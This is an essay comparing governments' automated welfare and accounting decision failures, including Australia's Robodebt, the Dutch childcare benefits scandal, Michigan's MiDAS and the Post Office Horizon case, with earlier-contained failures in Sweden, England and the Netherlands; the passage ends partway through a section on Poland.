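# Why some governments avoided automated decision disasters while others did not

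## Automated decisions, and what counts as a disaster

Many governments have used computers for decades to calculate benefits and taxes, look for fraud and collect debts. Since 2001, Australian law has let the head of the social security department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), from the country's Attorney-General's Department, counted 46 Acts with such a clause. Most of these systems attract no attention, but a few have wrongly billed or accused tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and the agencies kept using them for years. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). Other governments with comparable welfare states have no similar case on record. To explain that difference, we need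 to define some terms and consider what the lack of a recorded case means.

An automated decision is an official decision about a person that a computer system makes by itself, or shapes so heavily that no official really decides. The second kind is common. The Attorney-General's Department describes processes in which a computer recommends an outcome and an official, who is formally the decision-maker, approves it after little or no analysis.

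### From a data mismatch to a debt

A system can look for overpaid benefits and collect the debts it records without an official looking at the file at any stage. The agency first compares the income a claimant declared with the income the claimant's employer reported to the tax office, a step called data matching. Where the two differ, the software infers that the claimant under-reported and owes some of the benefit back. It then records a debt and sends a letter. If the claimant doesn't reply, the system may start recovery by withholding part of the next payment or taking a tax refund.

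Each link can go wrong. The two records may cover different periods or name the same employer differently, in which case a mismatch is not evidence of a debt. Clarke and two co-authors, in a case study of Robodebt, blame poor matching, faulty inference and weak legal foundations. They also stress that recipients had to prove their innocence with paperwork from years earlier. In ordinary debt collection, whoever demands the money must prove that it is owed. A letter that turns into a debt unless the recipient disproves it moves this burden of proof from the state to the citizen. Some recipients will have moved house, lost the payslips or never opened the letter.

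Other systems only produce a risk score, an estimate of how likely a person or case is to involve fraud, error or need. Officials use the score to choose whom to investigate. The harm from a wrong score depends on how the agency uses it. Carney's earlier chapter, *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), describes, for example, how several countries score unemployed people on their risk of staying out of work. A high score can lead to voluntary training or to compulsory programmes with sanctions, so the same mistake may bring a small benefit or a punishment.

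Software reaches these conclusions in two main ways. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote down. In an example from the Attorney-General's Department, a payment is available to applicants over 18, and the program reads the applicant's age from an identity document and approves the claim if the applicant is old enough. A learned model uses patterns found in data. If the law grants a payment for "charitable purposes", it is hard to list everything that counts as charitable, so a developer might train a model on past applications to infer whether a new one qualifies.

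Rule-based systems and learned models fail differently. A wrong rule is wrong for everyone in the same position until someone edits it. Rules also become outdated. Australia's federal ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies, reported in August 2025 on automatic cancellations of income support that ignored the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute, in *Automation* (2025), described that case as one where "the law is changed but the system isn't". Anyone with access to a written rule can compare it with the statute, whereas even the programmers of a learned model may be unable to explain a particular result. A learned model also picks up any bias in its past data. One study that Carney cites found that a Flemish tool for predicting long-term unemployment was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly put foreign-born job seekers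 in the high-risk group.

Two of the biggest failures used crude rules rather than learned models. In Carney's account, Robodebt did little more than fully automate an existing comparison of tax and benefit records by removing the human investigators. According to Ng's *Robogovt* (2025), Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct.

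Administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, give reasons and answer challenges, applies whether a person or a program decides. Before an agency automates a decision, it needs a legal basis, meaning a statute that permits it to decide by machine. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, tells the agency officials who send it drafting instructions in *Automated decision making* (2025) that a provision permitting automated decisions must name a human office-holder with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of the agency.

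The harder legal problem is discretion, an official's legal power to weigh the circumstances of the individual case. A statute grants discretion when, for example, it asks an official to judge whether someone is a "fit and proper person". A list of facts can't settle that question, because the official must also decide how much weight to give each fact. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automated Decision Making* (2025), advises agencies to avoid automating discretion until they have independent legal advice, since the courts have not yet said clearly when a human must exercise it.

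### Who can stop an agency

Before an automated system is used, the main checks come from parliament, which grants or refuses the legal basis, and from lawyers and regulators who review the plan. More bodies can act after launch. A court rules on whether a decision was lawful, and in many countries a tribunal can go further and remake the decision on the facts. Parliament can question ministers and open an inquiry. An ombudsman investigates complaints but usually can only recommend a remedy. The state's independent auditor examines spending and performance and reports to parliament. A data protection authority enforces privacy law, and in the European Union it can order an agency to stop processing personal data.

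Countries rely on these bodies to different degrees, and Carney observes that preventive procedures, tribunals and courts have all failed against automated welfare decisions. One reason is that courts and tribunals act only when someone complains. Tribunals corrected only 0.05 percent of Robodebts, a few hundred out of hundreds of thousands, according to *The Automated Welfare State*. A successful appeal cancelled one debt, but the system kept issuing others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the tribunal publish its significant first-level rulings on social security so that one claimant's win could help others. It also recommended a legal duty for agency heads to assist the ombudsman.

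### Four quantities

The total harm from an automated system's errors is roughly *n* × *e* × *h* × *T*, where *n* is the number of decisions a month, *e* is the share that are wrong, *h* is the harm each error does to the person affected, and *T* is the number of months until somebody corrects the errors.

Suppose two benefit offices run identical matching software and send the same number of letters. The first office asks each recipient for a payslip and does nothing else until a clerk has looked at the reply. The second tells each recipient that they owe a debt, and deductions start automatically.

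| | First office | Second office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a wrong letter to the person | €20 (an hour's bother) | €2,000 (benefit withheld) |
| Months until correction | 1 | 36 |
| Wrong letters in total | 500 | 18,000 |
| Total cost to the public | €10,000 | €36 million |

Both offices could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy. The second did 3,600 times as much harm.

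Even this understates the harm of delay, because an error usually does more damage the longer it stands. Suppose a wrong debt costs its victim €50 for each month it stays on the books, and the office issues 500 wrong debts a month. After six months the total is about €450,000. After 36 months it is about €16 million, which is 36 times the harm for six times the delay, because each month adds new victims and another €50 for each earlier one. A debt left long enough can also cause harm that a refund doesn't undo, such as an eviction.

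Real cases combine the four quantities differently. According to Ng, Michigan's system had an error rate of 93 percent and falsely identified more than 40,000 people, with penalties of four times the sum in question. Between 2000 and 2014, the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, relying on faulty accounting software. That is far fewer people than in Michigan, but some of them went to prison.

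An automated decision disaster is a run of wrong or unlawful automated decisions that seriously harms thousands of people and goes uncorrected for a year or more. In a contained failure, an automated system makes many errors, but somebody finds and corrects them before the harm becomes severe. These cut-offs are a judgment call. The Post Office case is borderline because staff, not software, took people to court. It counts as a disaster only if one includes the many sub-postmasters who never faced trial but paid for shortfalls that didn't exist.

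Officials already use parts of this measure. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which federal agencies use to rate planned systems, bases the impact level partly on how long a decision lasts and whether it is reversible. The Commonwealth Ombudsman likewise asks for more scrutiny, and a repair plan prepared in advance, where a decision could significantly harm a person. By contrast, the OECD reserves the term "AI disaster" for events that disrupt a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope, according to the summary in techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*. Most of the welfare cases would probably fail that test because they harmed scattered households without disrupting the lives of others.

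### When a failure becomes a fiasco

Political scientists call the public side of such episodes a policy fiasco. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Bovens, 't Hart and colleagues, 1999) defines a fiasco by how people come to see events. The public sees serious damage, traces it to particular officials or agencies, believes they could have foreseen and avoided it, and wants somebody to take the blame. After a flood, for example, public discussion shifts from the rainfall to the dikes that nobody built.

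Because this definition depends on perception, the size of a scandal may not match the harm done. *Revisiting the study of policy failures* (Bovens and 't Hart, 2016) gives an example from the early years of AIDS, when blood contaminated with HIV reached patients in several countries. In France, a limited number of infections set off one of the fiercest scandals since the Second World War, and a former prime minister ended up in a criminal court. Spain's medical authorities performed far worse, and many more avoidable infections followed, but there was little or no political fallout. The paper also uses a typology from the political scientist Michael Howlett, which sorts failures by magnitude (extent and duration) and visibility, and has a separate category for large failures with low visibility.

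Comparing countries by their famous automated decision scandals can mislead, because the list depends on both how much harm was done and how much of it was exposed. A country with weak newspapers or timid auditors could look very good. Jennings, Lodge and Ryan, who compared government blunders across countries, write that claims about which state governs worst usually come from studying one country with the benefit of hindsight.

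### Ways of avoiding disaster

The simplest way to avoid an automated decision disaster is not to automate the decision. A government may hold back out of good judgment, because of a legal obstacle, or because it lacks money and digital records. Another way is to use automated tools only to advise officials. Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia use profiling tools for the unemployed but leave the caseworker in control, according to *The Automated Welfare State*, whereas Australian caseworkers have little scope to override the tool's score.

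A government can also stop a system before launch or soon after. In July 2021, Australia shelved a plan to score disability claimants and assign each of them one of 400 template budgets. Finally, a government can launch a system, make mistakes and catch them early, which is the contained failure. Ordinary office habits help catch those mistakes. Case officers in a Swedish student welfare programme explained their calculations and let people correct wrong information on the spot, which Robodebt's recipients could not count on.

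These routes need different explanations, because a law that kept one country from building a system can't explain why another country caught an error in the third month.

The disasters with the best documentation come from Australia, the Netherlands, the US state of Michigan and the United Kingdom. The comparison is mostly with other European countries, among them Germany, Finland, Sweden and Denmark, though the line doesn't run neatly between nations: Australia, the Netherlands and Britain all dropped other systems. There are five main explanations for the difference:

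- Some countries' laws forbid agencies to decide by machine without a specific legal basis, or keep machines away from discretion, so the most dangerous systems never got built.
- Courts, auditors, ombudsmen, data protection authorities and journalists caught bad systems sooner in some places than in others.
- Disasters happened where ministers had promised savings or a crackdown on fraud, which gave officials reasons to ignore bad news.
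- Governments with skilled staff, and with contracts that let them inspect and change their software, could find and fix errors that others could not even see.
- The difference may be partly an illusion, because quieter countries may have harmed people too without anyone counting them.

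## Four failures: Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and the British Post Office

Each of the four best-documented failures began with records that didn't match: a claimant's earnings in Australia and Michigan, a parent's childcare payments in the Netherlands, and the cash in a post office branch in Britain. The software's role varied. In Michigan, software could issue a fraud finding with no official involved, while the Dutch tax office used software mainly to choose whom its staff would check.

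### Robodebt: a year's pay in 26 equal parts

The Australian Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through an agency called Centrelink, had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff checked the 20,000 or so most suspicious discrepancies by hand. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to give exact pay details. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in *Robodebt*, use evidence from a Senate inquiry to suggest that only about a quarter of the people contacted in these checks owed money.

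In March 2015 the cabinet approved a budget measure under which the department would examine 866,857 discrepancies from three past tax years. A pilot ran that year, and the full online version followed in September 2016. The programme had four successive names before it ended in late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department. The public used "Robodebt" for all of them.

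The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme considered the treatment of evidence the biggest change, according to the overview reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The department accepted the employer's income figure from the tax office unless the recipient showed otherwise, and officers no longer routinely asked the employer for details. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't supply enough documents, the software divided the tax figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt from the result.

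Dividing annual income evenly across 26 fortnights caused most of the trouble, because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and the tax office often had only a total for the year. For example, someone might earn A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights without claiming benefits. The job might then end, leaving the person on benefits with no earnings for the other 13 fortnights. The employer would report A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight.

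| | 13 fortnights in work, off benefit | 13 fortnights out of work, on benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings declared to Centrelink | No report needed | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparently undeclared | None | 13 × A$500 = A$6,500 |

All 13 nil reports were honest, but they look false next to the averaged figure, and A$6,500 seems to have gone undeclared. The debt would be smaller than that, because benefits taper as earnings rise. If the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the imaginary A$500 reduces each payment by A$200, and 13 payments make a debt of A$2,600. The department usually added a 10 percent penalty, so a person who owed nothing would be billed A$2,860.

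Averaging does no harm if the dates are right and the pay is steady. If the software had divided the A$13,000 over the 13 working fortnights, it would have assigned A$1,000 to each and nothing to the months on benefit. But employers only had to tell the tax office which financial year the pay fell in, and casual workers rarely earn the same amount every fortnight. Clarke and colleagues report that only 2 to 6 percent of people on the two main payments involved, one for unemployed people and one for young people, had stable earnings. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging also suited students badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The Social Security Act required the department to use actual fortnightly income, as government lawyers had noted in late 2014.

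### Robodebt: the letters and the debts

Recipients had a chance to avoid the averaged figure when the first letter asked them to go online and explain the discrepancy. The department left the compliance team's phone number off these letters to push people towards the website. It gave them 21 days to respond at first, and later 28. Clarke and colleagues calculate that some people needed payslips from more than seven years earlier. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.

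Many of the people concerned had left the benefit system years before, and the department wrote to their last known address or to an online government account they might no longer open. In the 2015 pilot, only about 40 percent made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that, if this pattern held, about 60 percent of the planned reviews would lead to probably inaccurate debts. The actual share was higher, and by 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

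Replying didn't always protect people either. Some logged on, saw the correct employer and the correct total for the year, and confirmed them, without being warned that the system would then spread the total over the whole period and calculate a debt. Because of software faults, the system also sometimes counted the same job twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms, and sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so a recipient who suspected a mistake couldn't easily find it.

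Besides withholding benefits and tax refunds, the department could take money from bank accounts. It also passed 305,977 debts, worth A$955 million, to private collectors, who recovered only about 11 percent of that sum, according to Clarke and colleagues.

The last trial before the launch covered about 1,000 people, but from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from a debt collector. One report was about a young man who had killed himself. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), and resumed after the ombudsman reported in April that the system followed the law. The system then ran for another two and a half years.

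### Robodebt in court

Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, for an opinion. He advised in September that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question.

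The Australian government conceded Deanna Amato's case. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the department had raised a debt of A$2,754 against her and written to an old address. It added a penalty when she didn't answer, then took her tax refund before she knew the debt existed. On 27 November 2019 the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The judge found "no probative material" for the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, as The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful.

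Eight days earlier the responsible minister had announced that the department would stop raising debts solely on averaged tax data. Lawyers filed a class action the same day. In May 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected on averaged debts and to cancel the rest. According to Justice Murphy's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,100. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower, at A$1.751 billion and A$746 million.

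### Two settlements

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the morning the trial was due to start. It agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. Most of this was in effect interest on money the government had held unlawfully. About 394,000 people qualified, and after A$8.4 million in approved legal costs, the average share works out at around A$260. People whose debts the government had cancelled before collecting any money got nothing, however much distress the letters had caused them.

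Justice Murphy thought the claimants could show that ministers and senior officials should have known better. He saw little evidence that they had actually known it was unlawful, and he preferred to explain the scheme as a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission, which began work in August 2022, then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class applied for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and knew of, or was indifferent to, the likely harm.

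The government settled again in September 2025, and Justice Beach (2026) approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, with the rest covering legal and administrative costs. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

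Claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 if the government wrongly collected money from them, and others can choose A$1,000 if they can show that the debt caused them loss. People with more serious claims can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers close relatives and partners who became ill after a death to which a Robodebt contributed. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS, so the compensation averages roughly A$3,800 each before the litigation funder takes its A$35 million. Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its October 2026 page *New robodebt class action settlement*. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the Amato orders.

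The National Anti-Corruption Commission also investigated six people. In March 2026 it found that two of them, both former officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the ombudsman. The commission cleared the remaining four. It didn't refer anyone to prosecutors, because some of the key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial.

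### How many people?

Published counts of Robodebt's victims run from 373,000 to 648,000, because they count different groups:

- In May 2020 the government identified 470,000 debts that rested wholly or partly on averaging, a figure repeated in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program*. These debts fell on 373,000 people, according to nestegg's *Government to repay 721 million generated via robodebt*.
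- The 433,000 people in the two court judgments belong to the same category. The number is larger because the government found more averaged debts as it went through its files.
- Carney's figures of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people probably cover the programme as a whole, including debts that officials worked out from payslips. The government's phrase "more than 500,000 victims", in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, seems to use the same broad count.
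- The 648,000 people in the first class action had all received a discrepancy letter and then a debt of some kind. For about 202,000 of them the final debt rested mainly on payslips or bank statements that they had supplied, and they received nothing in 2021.

The best figure for people with unlawful debts is 433,000. Some of them may actually have been overpaid benefits, but nobody can say how many because the department never gathered the evidence needed.

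### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim back part of the bill. The tax office pays this benefit in advance, using the parents' own estimates of their income and hours, and settles the account after the year ends, so corrections are routine. The scandal came from how the tax office made these corrections between about 2005 and 2019.

Each family had to pay part of its childcare bill. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her whole share, the tax office held that she had no right to any benefit for that year and reclaimed all of it. Suppose the bill was €13,000, the benefit was €12,000 and the parent could document only €800 of her €1,000 share. A proportionate correction might have cost her a few hundred euros, but the tax office would have demanded all €12,000. Gaps in paperwork, such as an unsigned contract, could have the same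 effect. Parents whom the office classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence couldn't get a repayment plan based on their income, and repaying €12,000 over 24 months means paying €500 a month.

Families came under suspicion in several ways, including through their childminding agencies. A fraud team that started in 2013 investigated these agencies and often treated all of an agency's customers as suspects. It stopped their payments first and examined their papers afterwards, sometimes very slowly. The National Ombudsman's report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) concerned 232 families affected by one such operation.

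The tax office also used a machine-learning model that gave each application a risk score, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used Dutch citizenship as a factor and gave higher scores to people without it. The official who checked an application got no explanation of its score. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the office €2.75 million in December 2021.

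The Dutch case was therefore the least automated of the three welfare cases. The model helped to decide which families were scrutinized, but officials set the size of the debts by applying a legal rule. It still belongs among automated decision disasters because the score guided the investigation and the officials who received it couldn't judge whether it was right.

The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020 and found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021, although Rutte also led the next one. A broader parliamentary inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law")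 in February 2024, and its members warned that similar scandals could still happen.

The often-cited figure of 26,000 parents is an estimate from around the time of the resignation, and it was too low. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and the government had accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each accepted parent receives at least €30,000, whatever the size of the original debt, and can claim more for larger losses. The government also cancels many of their other debts and pays smaller sums to their children. Working out the larger claims has been very slow, and thousands of families were still waiting in 2025.

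Some of the damage occurred outside the schemes themselves. Dutch authorities placed 1,675 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2021, according to Statistics Netherlands. The count doesn't show how many placements resulted from the debts, since families in financial trouble have more contact with child protection anyway.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and a discrepancy led to a fraud case. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of what happened next. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had felt entitled to benefits. Anyone who failed to answer within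 ten days, or who picked the wrong option, was judged to have committed fraud.

Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. Claimants might learn of the accusation only when the agency took part of a pay cheque or a tax refund.

The claimants also described a calculation very like Robodebt's. MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter of a year. If someone earned US$5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefit for the other nine, the calculation would show earnings of US$400 in each of the 13 weeks. The person's nine truthful reports of no income would then look false.

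Michigan's penalties were harsher than Robodebt's. The state's fourfold penalty, added to repayment, turned an alleged overpayment of US$2,000 into a demand for US$10,000, plus interest. Robodebt's 10 percent penalty would have added US$200.

The 93 percent error rate often quoted for MiDAS is a share of fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims, most of which never led to an accusation. The agency later rechecked 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made with no staff involvement, and it reversed roughly 21,000 of them.

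Staff had played some part in another group of about 31,000 findings, and the agency found that 44 percent of those were wrong. The two groups together contain a little under 35,000 mistaken accusations, which is probably the source of the commonly cited 34,000. Estimates of 40,000 or more come from the completed review of all fraud findings in the period. The two error rates also suggest that staff involvement made mistakes less likely.

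The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, a few months after claimants had sued in federal court. In a 2017 settlement of that suit, it agreed to review the old cases, and it refunded about US$21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages because the agency had violated their constitutional right to due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond. The state settled that October for US$20 million, covering only people whose money the agency had seized, a much smaller group than those it had accused.

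### Horizon and the Post Office

Most British post office branches are small businesses run by sub-postmasters under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Branch staff entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of every accounting period the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock. If the total was less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt.

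Bugs in Horizon could produce a shortfall when no money had gone missing. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen failed to close after the sub-postmaster entered a cash transfer of £8,000. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Staff traced that fault, but other sub-postmasters couldn't trace theirs because they couldn't see most of the data behind the balance. Fujitsu employees could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

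A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall could pay it, often from savings or loans. To be able to open the next morning, some instead signed accounts stating that the cash was there, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office then sent auditors, suspended people and ended contracts. In England and Wales it also brought its own prosecutions, using Horizon's figures as evidence, and sometimes dropped a theft charge if the accused pleaded guilty to false accounting. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, over a shortfall of about £74,000 that she had not caused.

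Staff took these decisions, but no one involved really questioned the computer's calculations. The prosecutions had largely stopped by 2015, though the Post Office kept defending the system. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 sub-postmasters sued as a group and settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. A few days later the judge ruled that bugs could and did cause false shortfalls and that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust".

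The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Reviewing the rest one at a time would have taken many years, and some victims were too distrustful or too ill to apply. Parliament therefore passed a law in May 2024 that quashed hundreds of convictions at once in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Scottish Parliament did the same for Scotland.

The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025, covering compensation and the effects on victims. Williams estimated that around 1,000 people were convicted on Horizon evidence. The figure of 736 is lower because it excludes cases brought by other bodies, such as the Crown Prosecution Service. He also concluded that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of what happened to them.

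Williams counted about 10,000 eligible claimants across the compensation schemes. Most had never been to court but had paid for false shortfalls or lost their branches. People with quashed convictions can accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for a full assessment, and many of the others have the same choice with a fixed sum of £75,000. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,000 people.

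### The four cases on one measure

The table gives only rough values for the four quantities behind total harm. Nobody knows how many correct demands the Dutch tax office or the Post Office issued, so for those two cases the table divides the number of wronged people by the number of months. The Robodebt share counts debts without a lawful basis, some of which may have been partly owed. Time runs from the start of the practice until the agency stopped it or a court rejected it, and compensation came later in every case.

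Robodebt stands out for its volume, about 9,000 unlawful debts a month. Horizon wronged perhaps 40 people a month, but it did so for 20 years.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions a month | About 15,000 debts | Unknown | About 1,000 fraud findings by computer alone | Unknown |
| Share wrong | About 59% | Unknown | 93% | Unknown |
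| Wrong cases a month | About 9,000 debts | About 240 parents | About 950 findings | About 40 sub-postmasters |
| Harm per error | Average claim of about A$4,100 per person | A whole year's benefit, often for several years | The alleged overpayment plus four times that sum | Payment of false shortfalls, loss of the branch, and about 1,000 convictions |
| Months until correction | 52 | About 170 | 22 | About 240 |

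## Systems that were stopped or corrected early

Many governments have ended or repaired automated systems that were going wrong or looked likely to. Sometimes the agency's own officials noticed a fault. In other cases a court or regulator stepped in, or a minister dropped the plan after criticism or disappointing results. But some systems ran for five years or more before anyone ended them.

### Wrong sanctions in Sweden

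People in some Swedish programmes for the unemployed must report their activities to the Public Employment Service every month. The service used a computer system to check that they met their obligations. If someone seemed not to have met them, the system issued a warning or withheld payments.

*Sweden* (Wills, 2019), an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that officials investigated the system after noticing that it wasn't producing some of the letters they expected. Their review, completed in 2018, found that 10 to 15 percent of its roughly 500,000 decisions were probably wrong, or 50,000 to 75,000 decisions. The agency blamed problems with the website and with registering reports handed in manually, among other things. Some jobseekers who had done everything right were probably sanctioned because the agency hadn't recorded their reports. In autumn 2018 the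 agency switched the system off and gave the work back to officials.

| | Swedish employment service | Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions in total | About 500,000 warnings and sanctions | 794,000 debts |
| Share wrong | 10–15% | About 59% |
| Wrong decisions | 50,000–75,000 | About 470,000 |
| Harm per error | A warning or a withheld payment | Average claim of about A$4,100 per person |
| Months until correction | Unknown, because nobody could say when the fault began | 52 |

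The biggest difference between the Swedish case and Robodebt is probably the harm per error. Suppose 60,000 Swedish decisions were wrong, half of them were only warnings, and each of the others cost somebody €100. The total loss would be €3 million, whereas Robodebt unlawfully collected about A$751 million. The Swedish error rate was also lower, and officials investigated without waiting for complaints. Any agency can easily compare the letters a system sends with the letters it should send. But the Swedish officials were somewhat lucky, because the wrong sanctions might have continued for much longer if the letters had gone out as expected.

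I would call this a contained failure, but only just.

 

Switching the system off prevented new errors but didn't correct the old ones. The agency promised to correct the case of anyone wrongly affected who got in touch, but it hadn't told the public that anything was wrong. Jobseekers found out months later, in February 2019, when the public broadcaster SVT reported it. Someone who thought they had lost a few days' benefit because they forgot a form had no reason to call. Wills reported that it was unclear whether the agency could identify the wrong decisions. If the fault had lasted for more than a year and thousands of people had lost weeks of income, the case would count as a disaster.

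The agency didn't become more cautious about automation afterwards. In the week of the SVT report, it announced a second system, which would decide who was entitled to state-subsidised jobs. Three weeks earlier, it had said it would lay off up to 4,500 of its 13,500 employees, which would leave fewer people to notice faults.

### Exam grades in England

England corrected a highly visible error in its 2020 exam grades within four days. The government had cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. On 13 August students learned that the model had lowered almost 40 percent of A-level grades, which decide university places. Students protested, some threatened legal action, and on 17 August the government went back to the teachers' grades.

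The students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Swedish jobseekers and Robodebt recipients got letters at different times and usually had no way of knowing that thousands of others had the same problem.

The exam boards also reissued all the grades, which is unusual. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that most organisations that dropped a system already in use did not change its past decisions. Even in England, some students had lost their first-choice university place by the time the grades changed.

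### SyRI in the Dutch courts

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch tool for finding welfare and tax fraud. It combined government records on people's work, property, education, pensions, income and debts, and used a risk model to flag addresses where fraud seemed more likely. A private foundation processed the records under pseudonyms and restored the names only for flagged addresses. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, traces the system back to 2008, although parliament didn't pass a law for it until 2014.

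Privacy groups, a trade union federation, a national council of benefit clients and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI, arguing that pooling everyone's records turned every resident into a suspect. The union federation also held public meetings in two Rotterdam neighbourhoods that the government had targeted with SyRI. Residents there asked why they had been chosen, and the mayor stopped using the system in the city.

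On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because the law didn't strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The court also criticised the secrecy around the model, which made it hard to check the system or challenge its results. The government didn't appeal. The responsible minister said the system hadn't been efficient or effective, and media reports suggested that it had found only cases the authorities already knew about.

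The claimants won their case against SyRI, the Dutch fraud-prediction system, without showing that it had falsely accused anyone. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income residents, but the court ruled on privacy, and they may have confused SyRI with the childcare benefits scandal. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm SyRI did.

The ruling came about six years after the law. The minister still wanted a new instrument, with better privacy safeguards, and by May 2020 campaigners were already fighting a data-sharing bill they called "Super SyRI".

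### Profiling the unemployed in Poland and Austria

Polish job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Staff asked each person questions, and software turned the answers into a score and assigned the person one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could get, and people with the third profile, who seemed furthest from finding work, got very little. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

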